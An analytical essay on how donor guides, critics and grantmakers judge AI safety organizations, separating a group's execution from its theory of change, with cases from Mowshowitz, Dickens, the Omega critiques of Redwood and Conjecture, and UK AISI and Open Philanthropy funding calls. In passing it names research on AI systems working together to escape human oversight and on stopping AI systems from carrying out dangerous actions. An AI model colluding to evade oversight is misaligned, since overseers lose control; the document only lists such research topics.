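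## Donor guides that endorse an organization only for readers who share its worldview

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders express most of their opinions as numbers that outsiders never see, but one of them, Mowshowitz, also explains his in prose. *The Big Nonprofits Post* (Mowshowitz, 2024) described the organizations he had liked in that year's round. A second edition in 2025 combined his findings from both rounds and added some groups that hadn't applied to either.

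In both editions he tells readers not to let him, or anyone else, decide for them which causes matter or which strategies are promising. He advises them to fund only groups they think are advancing good changes in effective ways. A reader who follows this advice already has a theory of change and mainly needs him to say whether each group is good at what it does. He says so for some organizations, but his summary labels don't show that judgment separately.

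### How Mowshowitz organizes the guide

He groups organizations by type of work, such as AI policy, alignment research, biosecurity, and programs that recruit or train people. Each entry lists the group's focus, its leader, how much money it could use and his confidence level, followed by his opinion in a few sentences to several paragraphs. Bold type in the table of contents marks the groups he is most confident recommending for modest donations, "if your goals and model of the world align with theirs". "Theirs" refers to the organizations, so readers are meant to compare their worldview with the organization's, not with his.

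High confidence means he has enough information to be confident that a group is "at least a good pick". Medium or low confidence means that he is less sure and that donors should do more of their own research. He adds that even a low rating is high praise, since most organizations wouldn't make the list.

In the 2025 edition, Mowshowitz silently leaves out any organization that he considers a poor use of extra money "even within its own cause and intervention area". This is the closest he comes to a conditional rating of execution, because he takes the cause and method as given and judges whether the group deserves more money. But donors can't use the omissions to identify badly run policy groups. A group may also be missing because it asked to be, because he had never heard of it or knew too little about it, or because he thought his full opinion would hurt it.

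There is no 2026 edition. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) offers an update on his top picks instead, because he hadn't had time to renew the list. In 2025 he had somewhat less confidence in groups he had last examined a year earlier, only because his information was old. The 2025 labels are probably less reliable now for the same reason.

### Four entries taken apart

The table sorts what he wrote in 2025 about four organizations. The Topos Institute does mathematics that might help with alignment. Apart Research runs hackathons, short events where teams work intensively on a problem. MATS finds mentors for people new to AI safety research, and Legal Advocacy for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is a legal team for lawsuits about catastrophic risk.

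| Organization and confidence | Execution | Theory of change | Basis for his opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topos, high | He is very confident that it can and will turn donations into mathematics | It probably amounts to nothing, but the upside is high and the downside very low | He has helped fund it before |
| Apart, low | He is confident in how it carries out the hackathon idea | He doubts that AI safety benefits from hackathons | He mostly considered the hackathons, though Apart told him it now focuses more on programs like MATS |
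| MATS, medium | It is very good at what it does, and its recruits are outstanding | Donors should fund it only if they want to support new alignment researchers | He relies partly on what others say |
| LASST, medium | He gives no opinion of how well it runs | Having lawyers ready in case things "get real quickly" is a good idea | He doesn't feel qualified to vet the operation |

He credits Topos and Apart with similar execution and doubts that either one's work will succeed, yet he gives them opposite labels. The labels seem to differ because of what he expects if the work does succeed. He sees a small chance that Topos will do something very valuable, while he thinks Apart's hackathons might only produce more variations on existing ideas. He praises Apart's staff in the same entry as the low rating, so a donor would be wrong to read the rating as a warning about them.

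MATS and LASST share a label for unrelated reasons, so a donor couldn't decide what to do from the label alone. He has heard only good things about MATS and calls the decision to fund it "a question of prioritization", so someone who wanted to train researchers could skip most of the work of investigating its team. He likes LASST's plan but can't judge its team, so someone who wanted to fund legal work would need to investigate its lawyers.

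### What "confidence" combines

Mowshowitz gives an organization a high rating only if he judges it favorably and has enough information to support that judgment. A lower rating can therefore mean that he has doubts or that he hasn't looked. He warns that his lack of confidence will often be due purely to lack of time. He rated the Long-Term Future Fund low, but wrote that he wasn't calling it bad and that this was "a true 'I do not know.'"

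The label changed between editions for several reasons. Convergence Analysis, which studies scenarios for how AI might develop, went from medium in 2024 to low in 2025. He still found the scenario work its most exciting activity, but he thought the subject was less neglected than a year earlier. He recorded no decline in the quality of the work. The Center for Long Term Resilience, a British think tank, also fell. The people who had investigated it were impressed, and a contact with UK government experience liked it. He lowered his confidence because he worried that its policy requests were too moderate, that it was large, and that Britain might have little influence elsewhere. Of these worries, only the one about size could concern execution, and it may have been about cost instead.

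The Existential Risk Observatory, a small Dutch group, had moved from publicity to research on how governments could pause AI development, which made its record less informative. He wrote that he had therefore "bumped them down to low confidence", although the label above that sentence still reads medium.

He can rate an organization highly without expecting it to succeed. He gave a high rating to the Bramble Center, which runs workshops on practical courage, while saying that he absolutely did not have high confidence it would succeed. He was confident that the gamble was worth taking and that the people involved should get the chance.

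The labels also follow his priorities to some degree. Counting them in the 2025 edition gives this:

| Type of work | Entries | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research, policy and education (six categories) | 46 | 27 | 8 | 11 |
| Recruiting and training people | 19 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Biosecurity | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

He is skeptical of putting more money into training programs because so many good organizations already lack funding. Only about a quarter of the training programs have a high rating, compared with 59% of organizations in AI research, policy and education. Two of the five highly rated training programs are the Center for Applied Rationality, whose board he sits on, and the Bramble Center, which he calls "kind of a spin-off" of it.

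His skepticism may have lowered the ratings directly. It may also have lowered them by giving him less reason to investigate, because he set this kind of work aside during the 2025 round. Two of the low-rated programs, both in Africa, are on the list because of other people's endorsements. The programs might also be weaker than the research groups. A donor can't tell which of these explanations is right from the count or by sorting the online version of the list by confidence.

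### Whether a reader with another worldview can use it

He does recommend organizations whose views he rejects. The Foundation for American Innovation promotes new technology and tries to influence AI policy from the political right. He reports strong disagreements with two of its AI specialists, one of whom was perhaps the most important opponent of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He still rated the foundation highly, partly because he had private reasons to think it was effective and partly because it can talk to Republicans in their own terms. He gave the same rating to Encode, a youth group that had campaigned for SB 1047, so he was probably not rating groups only by whether they agreed with him.

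His entry on MIRI is more explicit about the condition. He wants MIRI to have the money to pursue whatever strategy it thinks best, even where he disagrees, but tells readers to donate "if and only if this aligns with your model and preferences". He thinks the Charter Cities Institute would be a great choice for donors who, unlike him, don't believe that AI will soon transform the world. He calls ALLFED, which prepares food supplies for after a nuclear war, a relatively better choice for people who expect AI to remain "a normal technology for a while".

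These are conditional endorsements, but he gives each organization only one label. He rates both Charter Cities and ALLFED medium and doesn't say how he would rate them if he assumed AI would change little. A reader with that worldview has to rely on the text instead of the label.

The text is also less informative for such readers, because his own worldview determined which groups he examined closely. He called Secure DNA, which screens orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences, an excellent idea, but said he hadn't had time to confirm that it was "the real deal" because he had other priorities even if it was. A donor who worries more about engineered pandemics than about AI learns that he likes the plan, which she probably liked already, but nothing about the team. He has worked alongside some of the AI policy groups, however, and can describe how they operate.

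He also says the Effective Institutions Project has had "some big wins", including helping to improve safety practices at a major AI company, but he agreed to keep the details confidential. Whether better practices at one company are a big win depends on whether they would prevent a catastrophe. A reader who thinks they wouldn't can't use the confidential evidence to judge how competently the project did its work.

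So the guide is probably most useful to donors who share his concern about AI but disagree with him about methods. A donor who believes in hackathons can conclude from his entry on Apart that it runs them well. Donors who disagree with him about which problems matter will more often find that he never checked how well an organization does its work.

### Guides that choose a strategy first

Mowshowitz reviews organizations one by one across many strategies, as the pseudonymous writer Larks did in earlier reviews that *GiveWell for AI safety* cites. Other guides choose a strategy and compare only the groups that pursue it. This should make execution easier to judge, since the groups are all attempting something similar.

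Michael Dickens does this in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025). He argues that AI acting against human intentions is the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and that policy and advocacy receive much less attention than technical research. He wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe. He doesn't expect the campaign for a ban to work, and describes it as a bad plan that is less bad than the others he has heard. He used similar reasoning the year before, and both times he applied it to his own money.

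He planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organizes protests and letter-writing campaigns. He mostly explained why protests are worth supporting and why a donation would matter, and wrote very little about how well the group runs its protests and campaigns. He wrote that almost nobody else was doing this work in the United States, that the group was small and that no grantmaker supported it. After studying research on protests, he was also fairly confident that peaceful ones help, although the best evidence covers nationwide protests and not small ones like PauseAI's.

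Dickens's clearest comment on execution is about PauseAI's new lobbyist, who he says has less experience than the lobbyists at some other AI safety groups. He preferred this lobbyist anyway because he knew him to be working straightforwardly on extinction risk. At other organizations he saw complicated political maneuvering that he couldn't evaluate. Most information about political work comes from the people doing it, and he doesn't trust them to assess themselves honestly. He also thinks AI safety groups have often claimed to prioritize extinction risk and then done something else. Since he can't observe a lobbyist's skill, he relies on whether the lobbyist openly shares his goal.

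Choosing a strategy also left Dickens with many questions about theory of change. Protests, lobbying, policy research and public demonstrations of AI's dangers could all contribute to a ban, but each depends on different people responding in different ways. Dickens is less enthusiastic about policy research than about advocacy, and had to weigh this against his view that MIRI approaches policy research better than anyone else. A guide would have to cover a much narrower strategy, perhaps only protests, for the groups in it to differ mostly in execution. By his count, two groups in the United States ran protests, and he had concerns about the disruptive tactics of one of them.

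Nottingham's exercise went further in this direction, since the six groups she couldn't rank all had similar aims. She chose groups that try to make AI systems themselves safe, partly because outsiders find that work harder to assess and funders were neglecting to evaluate it.

She suggested that Manifund let experts respond to a project with one click, anonymously if they wished. One of her sample responses, "Right idea, wrong team", separates the two judgments. Another was "Low-probability, high-upside bet: support", which is roughly what Mowshowitz thinks of Topos. None of her examples described a good team with the wrong idea, which would have fit his opinion of Apart. Manifund planned to adopt some of her proposals, but Nottingham didn't say which.

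### What two guides say about the same organization

Four of Nottingham's six organizations appear in Mowshowitz's 2025 edition, and he rates all four high, so his ratings wouldn't have helped her rank them. The other two, Coordinal Research and Luthien, are absent for unknown reasons. His comments are slightly more useful. He expected good research from Simplex, though it impressed him less than Timaeus, which works in the same area. His sources had become less enthusiastic about Orthogonal. He thought the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory was worth continuing even if its progress was disappointing, but had decided not to spend time on the theory himself. He praised the Center for AI Safety mostly for its advocacy, while Nottingham had listed it for its technical work.

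Dickens and Mowshowitz both discussed at least four organizations in 2025. Dickens mainly wants a ban, while Mowshowitz supports a much wider range of approaches. The table compares what they said about each group's record and what they doubted.

| Organization | Record, according to Mowshowitz | Record, according to Dickens | Doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | It has accomplished a lot, and its book was at least a modest success on its own terms | The book's launch went better than he would have predicted | Mowshowitz disagrees with parts of its approach; Dickens prefers advocacy to policy research |
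| Palisade Research | Its demonstrations of AI's dangers have mattered, and its leader is a good person to continue them | It remains one of his favorite AI safety nonprofits | Dickens got no reply when he asked about its finances |
| Existential Risk Observatory | It got an article into *TIME* and helped with prominent events for little money | It has published in international media | Mowshowitz thinks its record is less relevant now; Dickens prefers other methods to media work |
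| Encode | It did a lot with volunteers and little money, including work on SB 1047 | It has a good record of political action, including co-sponsoring SB 1047 | Mowshowitz fears it will drift toward left-wing causes; Dickens doesn't know what its local chapters do |

They agree fairly closely about what these groups have achieved, and most of their doubts concern direction or method. We would expect this if people with different strategies could agree about execution. But four organizations are too few to show that they can, especially since both authors were writing about groups they considered worth a donor's attention. If one author admired a team and the other left it out as incompetent, neither guide would show the disagreement.

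Their worldviews are also similar relative to the full range of opinion. Both take seriously the possibility that AI will kill everyone, so both count work on SB 1047 as an achievement. Someone who thought the bill would have damaged a valuable industry might accept that Encode campaigned skillfully but wouldn't call its record good.

Dickens and Mowshowitz also did not judge independently. They relied on some of the same public successes, such as the book and the bill, which are weak evidence about management or finances. Dickens trusts the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than any other grantmaker and mentioned its interest in Palisade. Mowshowitz was one of the fund's recommenders that year.

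## Published critiques of Redwood Research and Conjecture

In 2023 a few people using the name Omega published long criticisms of two AI safety labs, Redwood Research and Conjecture. Donor guides mostly cover groups they recommend and include little criticism of others. Both labs responded to Omega, as did many readers. Much of the argument was about whether the labs had done poor work or the critics had judged them by the wrong standard.

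*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (Omega, 2023) began in March with Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021. Redwood had received about $21 million, nearly all of it from Open Philanthropy, and spent about a third on an office it ran for other groups. The June installment covered Conjecture, a London company that had raised about $10 million, mostly from venture capitalists.

The main authors were a technical AI safety researcher with over four years' experience and a nontechnical person from the effective altruism community. They explained their purpose fully only after readers asked. They wrote that people new to AI safety tend to apply to the most prominent organizations because they don't hear the frank criticism, which happens in private conversations. They chose labs with more than $10 million a year and little outside evaluation.

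The critiques of Redwood and Conjecture drew on published research, interviews, the critics' own observations and conversations with employees. The critics sent each lab a draft and logged their own later changes to the posts. Omega said the Redwood post took at least 50 hours and regretted not showing the final version to reviewers outside Redwood.

The critics stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers, and warned that they might have something to gain. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* called this kind of accusation "a very obvious vector for abuse." Because the critics are anonymous, readers also can't find out which strategies they favor or check whether those preferences affected their opinion of the staff.

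### The charges

The table sorts the main charges and shows what a reader would have to believe about strategy to accept each one.

| Lab | Charge | Type | What it assumes about strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood | It produced too little good research for its money | Output quality | Papers capture most of the value of the work |
| Redwood | It had few senior machine-learning researchers | Staffing | Its problems require conventional machine-learning experience |
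| Redwood | It fired people with little warning, and many staff burned out | Management | Very little |
| Redwood | It rarely wrote for academic machine-learning researchers | Strategy | Safety research needs their criticism and cooperation |
| Conjecture | Its posts had unclear hypotheses and selective evidence | Output quality | Even early ideas need clear claims and some testing |
| Conjecture | It grew to at least 22 people before it had promising results | Management | A lab should find a good agenda before expanding |
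| Conjecture | It described its aims differently to investors and to AI safety researchers | Management | Very little |
| Conjecture | Investors could push it into the race to build stronger AI | Strategy | Faster AI progress is dangerous |
| Conjecture | Its outreach to politicians and the media risked being alarmist | Strategy | Sounding the alarm could do more harm than good |

The criticism of Redwood's academic engagement is the one that most clearly depends on a judgment of its strategy. As the critics understood it, Redwood did much of its research to decide what to work on next. It hoped to influence AI companies through people it knew, and some of its leaders thought weak papers could do harm. Someone who accepted this plan wouldn't count the lack of a paper as a failure. Omega replied that writing up a project takes only 10–20% of the time spent on it, that other labs could use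 the results, and that personal connections are an unreliable way to influence a company.

Redwood's publishing strategy also limited what outsiders could know about its execution. Open Philanthropy could learn about unpublished projects through its close connections to Redwood, but other donors couldn't. Some of the critics' reviewers had seen unpublished work and thought it was generally weaker than the published work, but readers had no way to check that assessment.

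Even the complaints about management partly involve a worldview. Redwood's leaders expected AI to transform the world soon, and the critics believed this made the leaders see work culture as less pressing, which Redwood disputed. The critics answered that even if powerful AI is close, the field will need researchers for years, so a lab that burns them out in less than a year hurts its own cause. This is close to a conditional rating, since the critics assume Redwood's timelines and still judge its management poor.

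### A project that failed

Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised Redwood and was one of Open Philanthropy's advisors in the MIRI review, made the clearest attempt to separate execution from strategy. He was responding to the critics' account of an early Redwood project, which aimed to build a system that would never write about someone getting injured. Redwood's researchers trained a classifier to filter such passages out of a language model's writing, looked for examples that fooled it, and trained it on those as well. Some passages still got through, and the researchers could find them just by sampling at random.

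The critics called this "wholly unsurprising." Hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade on similar defenses with little success, and Redwood had chosen a harder version of the problem. The critics thought a better literature search could have saved considerable time and money.

Steinhardt replied that Redwood had failed in execution and not in its choice of problem. He said a typical machine-learning researcher would have called the goal infeasible, but people had said the same about many of his own most successful projects. In his view, Redwood's mistake was to spend several months on approaches it should have abandoned after one or two. It had also pursued two ambitious goals at once, making the system safe against any input and using a definition of failure that relied on human judgment instead of a mathematical rule.

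The critics answered that they didn't object to the choice of problem either, and revised the post to say so. Once the two sides separated strategy from execution, they agreed on much of both, although they had seemed to disagree about strategy. They still differed about the remedy, because the critics wanted more reading beforehand and Steinhardt wanted faster experiments.

Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, disputed part of the factual account. He said the team had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before starting, and hadn't misunderstood the state of the field. Steinhardt did think that unfamiliarity with earlier work had slowed the later stages and left the team stuck for a few weeks on what turned out to be a standard problem.

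The project was a success by academic standards, since NeurIPS, a leading conference, accepted the paper. But Steinhardt had the impression that reviewers most liked the human definition of failure, which he recalled Redwood adding somewhat arbitrarily. Redwood cared mainly about the other goal. A donor who took the acceptance as evidence of good execution would have been relying on reviewers who valued a different part of the work than Redwood did.

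### Choosing a standard for the output

Soares had argued that outsiders couldn't judge MIRI's progress without understanding its goals. Redwood's and Conjecture's work was much closer to ordinary machine learning than MIRI's, so comparing it to academic research should have been easier, but those comparisons still caused problems.

The critics wrote that Redwood had 3.5 times the funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an academic group at Berkeley, but not 3.5 times the output. The funding ratio appears to include money Redwood spent on office space for other organizations. Redwood's own operations cost about $6.6 million a year, 2.2 times CHAI's $3 million. Redwood looks worse per dollar than per person because, as the critics acknowledged, the two had similar numbers of people working on alignment, but Redwood paid its engineers several times what academic researchers earn.

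They also noted that Sergey Levine's lab at Berkeley had published five papers of comparable quality in 2022 on a much smaller budget, though these papers were less relevant to alignment. The comparison is therefore mostly about output quality, and a donor who wants to reduce AI risk can't conclude from it that Levine's lab is a better use of their donation.

Redwood and its critics also disagreed about which work to judge. The critics treated the paper "Interpretability in the Wild" as Redwood's best published research. Thomas considered causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of what happens inside a neural network, substantially more important. Omega agreed that causal scrubbing was more novel but wasn't sure it would provide a workable solution.

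Conjecture's defenders objected that the critics were judging a "hits-based" lab by its average output. Such a lab tries many unlikely ideas, hoping one will succeed, so most of its early work will look poor even if the staff are excellent. Marius, a commenter who said he had no stake in Conjecture, thought it was unfair to hold its posts to the standard of conference papers because the company had presented them as preliminary.

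Another commenter, Rohin, asked how funders were supposed to decide in that case, since anyone can claim to be pursuing hits. He wanted defenders to give specific reasons for expecting this team to find one. The critics later added that $10 million would pay for about 33 person-years at $300,000 each, which they thought was more than enough to try a variety of approaches. They also expected good researchers to fail in informative ways, for example by showing others which ideas not to pursue.

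In their original post, the critics called most of Conjecture's research low quality compared with the average conference paper, and said that all of it combined would at best match a workshop paper, which has a much lower bar. After the objections, they revised the post to make the workshop paper the appropriate standard and said that Conjecture's combined research didn't meet it. Their verdict stayed negative under the lower standard, which could mean that the work was weak by any reasonable measure, or that the critics had formed an overall opinion and fitted the standard to it.

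Steinhardt and Marius both suggested looking at how a lab responds to failure. This is probably fairer to a lab with unusual aims, because an evaluator can ask whether it dropped a dead end quickly without judging whether the original goal was wise. By Steinhardt's account, Redwood did rather badly on this measure. Conjecture did better by Marius's account, since its researchers were unhappy with the speed and quality of their first big project and switched to sprints of about two weeks. However, evaluators need to know what happened inside the lab. Steinhardt knew because he had worked with Redwood, which also gave him a reason to judge it leniently.

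Judgments about staffing also depended on the research agenda. The critics compared Redwood's most experienced machine-learning researcher, who had spent four years at OpenAI, to a new PhD graduate. Several commenters thought four years at a top AI company was better preparation than a PhD. One of them argued that conventional experience isn't very helpful for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and can even teach bad habits. But this commenter agreed with the critics that Redwood should hire more experienced people, especially for work like the injury project.

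Steinhardt rated Buck Shlegeris, then Redwood's chief technology officer, above most people with PhDs in machine learning. He thought Shlegeris was weaker at experiments but very strong conceptually. Some of the critics revised their opinion of Shlegeris after reading Steinhardt's assessment.

The critics also said that Conjecture had overstated its expertise and standing to government, and when asked to explain, they mainly cited its weak research. Erik, a researcher at CHAI, thought research quality was the wrong test. In his view, a government adviser needs to have thought hard about AI safety and to know the range of opinion in the field, and he considered Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, reasonably good at both. By that standard, a lab with weak research can still do competent policy work.

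### Whether hostility to the strategy affected the charges

Conjecture's leaders called the draft a "hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line. They agreed that the company's research output had been weak and said they had already written this publicly. But they in effect accused the critics of a halo effect, because they believed that disagreements over strategy were "bleeding into reputational accusations." Conjecture opposed the development of superintelligent AI and had criticized other AI safety groups for supporting the companies building it.

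The critics denied it, saying they were worried about the same companies and that Conjecture's opinions on them weren't especially controversial. Readers couldn't check this because the critics were anonymous. The halo explanation also can't account for the charge of weak research, which Conjecture accepted.

It is more plausible for the charges about trust, many of which relied on confidential sources. The critics had heard that Conjecture gave investors a much more product-focused account of its plans than it gave people in AI safety. Marius had heard from current and former staff that Leahy was very direct with investors about reducing the risk of catastrophe. Outsiders had no way to settle this factual dispute.

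The critics also criticized Leahy for changing his mind. He had co-founded EleutherAI, which released AI models openly, and then Conjecture, which had a very restrictive policy on sharing its research. A commenter objected that people should be free to update their beliefs. The critics replied that he had moved from one extreme to the other without substantial new evidence or much public explanation. They found some of his arguments for open release plausible, so their complaint was mostly about how he chose his positions. A rater can treat this as a matter of execution quality, although a rater who found the new position obviously right would probably ask for less explanation.

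One reader asked why Conjecture got so little credit for campaigning to stop the most advanced AI development. The post seemed to assume that technical research was the only way forward, and it recommended jobs on the safety teams of companies trying to build that AI. For someone who wants this development stopped, the campaign might be Conjecture's main output and the research a side project.

JWS, a commenter on *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, suggested separating Conjecture's organizational problems from the question of which research approach was best. The critics replied that they didn't favor any particular approach and that they gave the most weight to outputs, though strategy and governance also mattered. They didn't publish separate ratings.

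The Conjecture post had a net score of 113 from 80 votes on the Effective Altruism Forum, but only 13 from 66 votes on LessWrong, a forum with many of the same readers. One suggested explanation was that Conjecture's short timelines and pessimism were closer to opinion on LessWrong, so readers there took the criticism personally. If so, worldview may affect how people receive criticism of execution. The difference in scores is weak evidence for this, because people may vote on a post's tone or its anonymity, and nobody knows how many voted on both sites.

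### Commenters with mixed verdicts

Several people praised some aspects of Conjecture and criticized others. Marius doubted that its new research direction, cognitive emulation, which aimed to build AI systems that reason in humanlike steps, was the most effective thing it could do. He also criticized its leadership. But he defended its earlier output, including work on sparse autoencoders (a method for finding meaningful patterns inside a model), which had led several independent researchers he knew to change direction. He thought it was reasonable for people who believed in cognitive emulation to work there.

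Another commenter knew Conjecture's founders from EleutherAI and considered Leahy a friend. This person wasn't persuaded by the attack on Leahy's character, but said that only a few of the company's posts had reached the expected quality and that its published research gave little basis for recommending it.

Replying to Omega in *Omega's Shortform*, Oli disagreed strongly with both critiques but thought the discussion of character was the most important part of the Conjecture post. The person who shared the Redwood critique in *[Linkpost] Critiques of Redwood Research* warned that they didn't necessarily endorse its main conclusions. This person had talked to people who had worked at Redwood, and thought the critics had identified some real problems in its work culture, though it was hard to say what Redwood should do about them.

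Other readers each gave judgments that were all favorable or all unfavorable. One thought Conjecture was attempting something that might save the world, dismissed the criticisms of its chief executive, and wanted it to have more staff and money. This could be a halo effect, or the reader might have had separate reasons for each opinion. Among the commenters on Conjecture, Marius is the best example of someone who separated execution from theory of change, and Steinhardt is the best example among those on Redwood. But both volunteered their opinions, and people who couldn't separate the two judgments had no reason to say so.

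### What has happened since 2023

Thomas accepted much of the criticism of Redwood's management. He called expanding too quickly Redwood's most important error and said that Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, its main funder, had warned him about it several times. People who supported Redwood's work had therefore seen the same fault as its anonymous critics. Thomas also thought Redwood produced too little research, largely because of how he and his colleagues had organized and managed it.

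Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research*, a compiled reference page, reports that Shlegeris has since become Redwood's chief executive. It also quotes him as saying that the injury project "went kind of surprisingly badly" and reports that the experience influenced Redwood's strategy. Shlegeris and Greenblatt published almost four hours of conversation as *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, partly as a public record of the organization's history. A donor shouldn't treat the 2023 post as a description of Redwood now.

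These changes don't show that the critics were wrong in 2023, since Thomas agreed with them about the pace of research and growth. Shlegeris's promotion suggests Redwood shared Steinhardt's high opinion of him, but it isn't independent evidence of his ability. His remark about the injury project fits both the critics' view that the failure was predictable and Steinhardt's view that Redwood was too slow to move on.

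Conjecture's record is harder to judge. Sparse autoencoders later became a popular tool among interpretability researchers, which supports Marius's opinion of that early work. It is weaker evidence about the company, because Conjecture had already dropped interpretability for cognitive emulation, and Lee Sharkey, the lead author of its post on the method, had left. A donor who judged the research correctly in 2022 would have learned little about the staff who remained a year later.

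## Funders who settle the strategy before judging applicants

Redwood both chose its injury project and carried it out, so its critics had to work out whether the choice or the execution had gone wrong. A funder can make the two easier to separate by choosing the problem first and then looking for people to work on it. In principle, the funder then only has to judge the applicants.

Kim distinguishes three jobs: diagnosis, design and execution. When funders wait for proposals, each applicant has to do all three. Kim wants funders to hire full-time strategists instead and publish detailed, pre-scoped project plans that people apply to carry out. Assessors would then only have to decide whether a person could execute the plan, which Kim calls "a much easier judgment" than assessing a new idea and an unknown person at once.

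Some grantmakers already think of projects themselves and ask people they know to run them. Kim points out that they have little time for this and can only approach people in their own networks. Sometimes they persuade someone to apply, then discover while evaluating the application that the person isn't a good fit.

Being turned down for a funder's own project is unpleasant but unusually informative. Unlike CAIP's director, the applicant knows that the idea probably wasn't the problem, though the funder may just have found a better candidate.

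Kim gives two examples of organizations that separate the jobs. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, runs an open call called the Launch Sequence for projects that would prepare the world for advanced AI. Contributors don't have to intend to carry out the projects themselves. The institute pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and $1,000 for ideas, then helps find funders and a leader. At Atlas Computing, Evan Miyazono wants to employ full-time strategists to find and scope problems that no existing organization covers.

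Published plans would also make conditional ratings easier. If a funder writes down the problem, the reasons for working on it and the expected results, a skeptic won't have to guess which assumptions to grant, as some of MIRI's reviewers had to in 2016. The large funding calls for AI safety are less detailed. Funders choose the research areas, but applicants design their own projects.

### The Alignment Project's five criteria

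The Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, leads the fund, and governments, companies and philanthropists contribute to it. It launched in July 2025 with £15 million and typically offered £50,000 to £1 million per project.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals: to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and to design systems that don't attempt them. It lists research questions by discipline, some in much more detail than others. The institute says the difference in detail mostly reflects what its staff and collaborators have worked on, not which areas matter most, and it welcomes projects that address either goal without matching a listed problem.

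Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for assessing it, which the table sorts by the kind of judgment each requires.

| Criterion | What applicants should show | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The research would advance the fund's aims | Theory of change |
| Feasible | The methods, schedule and budget are realistic | Mostly execution |
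| Innovative | The work is original and advances research on safe AI | Both |
| Actionable | The work has tangible outputs and a route to practical use | Mostly theory of change |
| Likely to deliver | The team has the expertise, track record and resources it needs | Execution |

UK AISI settled the general direction but still asked about each project's theory of change. An assessor could agree that preventing dangerous actions matters but doubt that a particular theorem would help prevent them.

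Applicants had to pass all five criteria, so a strong team couldn't make up for an irrelevant project, as it might if scores were averaged. UK AISI published no weights or numerical scale. When asked which criteria counted most, it replied that it evaluated expressions of interest "holistically" (UK AISI, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). Each funder in the coalition could also score applications by its own criteria.

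Advisers called Research Sponsors reviewed the expressions of interest. Shortlisted applicants then spent about four weeks improving their proposals with an assigned sponsor. A separate panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. UK AISI kept sponsors off the panel to avoid "advocacy bias", since a sponsor who has helped write a proposal may want it to succeed. UK AISI does not describe dividing the criteria between reviewers, so the same reviewer could apparently judge both a project's relevance and its team.

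UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. About seven in eight applicants therefore failed before the panel met, while 59% of those shortlisted succeeded. The shortlisted applicants had worked with UK AISI's staff to sharpen their "theory of change, execution plan and budgets". Before the panel read the proposals, UK AISI had presumably removed most of those it considered irrelevant and helped improve the reasoning in the rest. A well-argued plan at that stage may therefore reflect UK AISI's work as much as the applicant's.

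The winners still had very different theories of change. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the study of rules and incentives to controlling AI systems. Physicists and computer scientists often disagree about whether such theory transfers to real models. A Stanford team is trying to make AI training more predictable. Two assessors could share both of UK AISI's goals but disagree about which project would do more to achieve them.

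The institute has closed applications and, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026.

### Open Philanthropy's stars and daggers

Before it became Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy ran a larger call, its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research, on which it expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months. Its staff consulted technical advisors and chose 21 research areas. They starred eight favorites, including tests of whether AI systems could work together to escape human oversight, and marked three areas where they would have a high bar. They also expected to fund some research outside the list, but gave priority to research within it.

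The stars and daggers seem to be relevance ratings that Open Philanthropy published before it saw any applicants. They made rejections slightly easier to interpret, because an applicant rejected in a starred area had more reason than one rejected in a daggered area to suspect that Open Philanthropy doubted the specific project or the team.

Open Philanthropy gave eligibility criteria for individual areas, but the call had no general list of criteria, no weights and no scoring scale. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. If the grant evaluators wanted to know more, they asked about research plans, organizational structure, timeline and budget, and they discussed larger grants further to address their main concerns.

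Open Philanthropy also warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its two motivations. It wanted safety techniques for AI agents with nearly human ability, and techniques that would still work on systems far more capable than humans. Even an applicant who had chosen a starred topic might therefore have to defend a theory of change.

### Calls that ask about success and impact separately

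Coefficient Giving came closer to two separate ratings in another call, its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed in February 2026. It said it would mainly evaluate how likely a project was to succeed and how much the project could improve high-stakes decisions if it did. The second rating isolates the project's value by assuming good execution, as Dewey did when he estimated the chance that a mature version of MIRI's agenda would help.

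The evidence for the two answers overlaps. Coefficient Giving counts experience in machine learning or forecasting toward a project's chance of success, and experience working with high-stakes decision-makers toward its impact. This is sensible, because a team with contacts in government is more likely to get its forecasts used. But as in the MIRI review, using the team's experience for both scores links them even without a halo effect.

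The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, makes a similar split. Under its *Assessment Criteria*, assessors consider how important the results would be "if the project is successfully executed". Under feasibility, they consider both whether the problem is tractable in general and whether the team can carry out the project. An assessor who thinks nobody could solve the problem might therefore give the same low score as one who thinks a better team could.

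Other calls fix the subject but put theory of change first. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, mainly invited work in six areas, such as law and international governance. Its first criterion was whether the project had a plausible strategy for reducing catastrophic risk from AI that justified the proposed activities. Track record and strategic judgment came next, and staff focused on these three criteria when reading expressions of interest. They too assessed applications holistically. An area as broad as law includes many incompatible plans, so choosing it leaves most of the strategy undecided.

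### Working on someone else's plan

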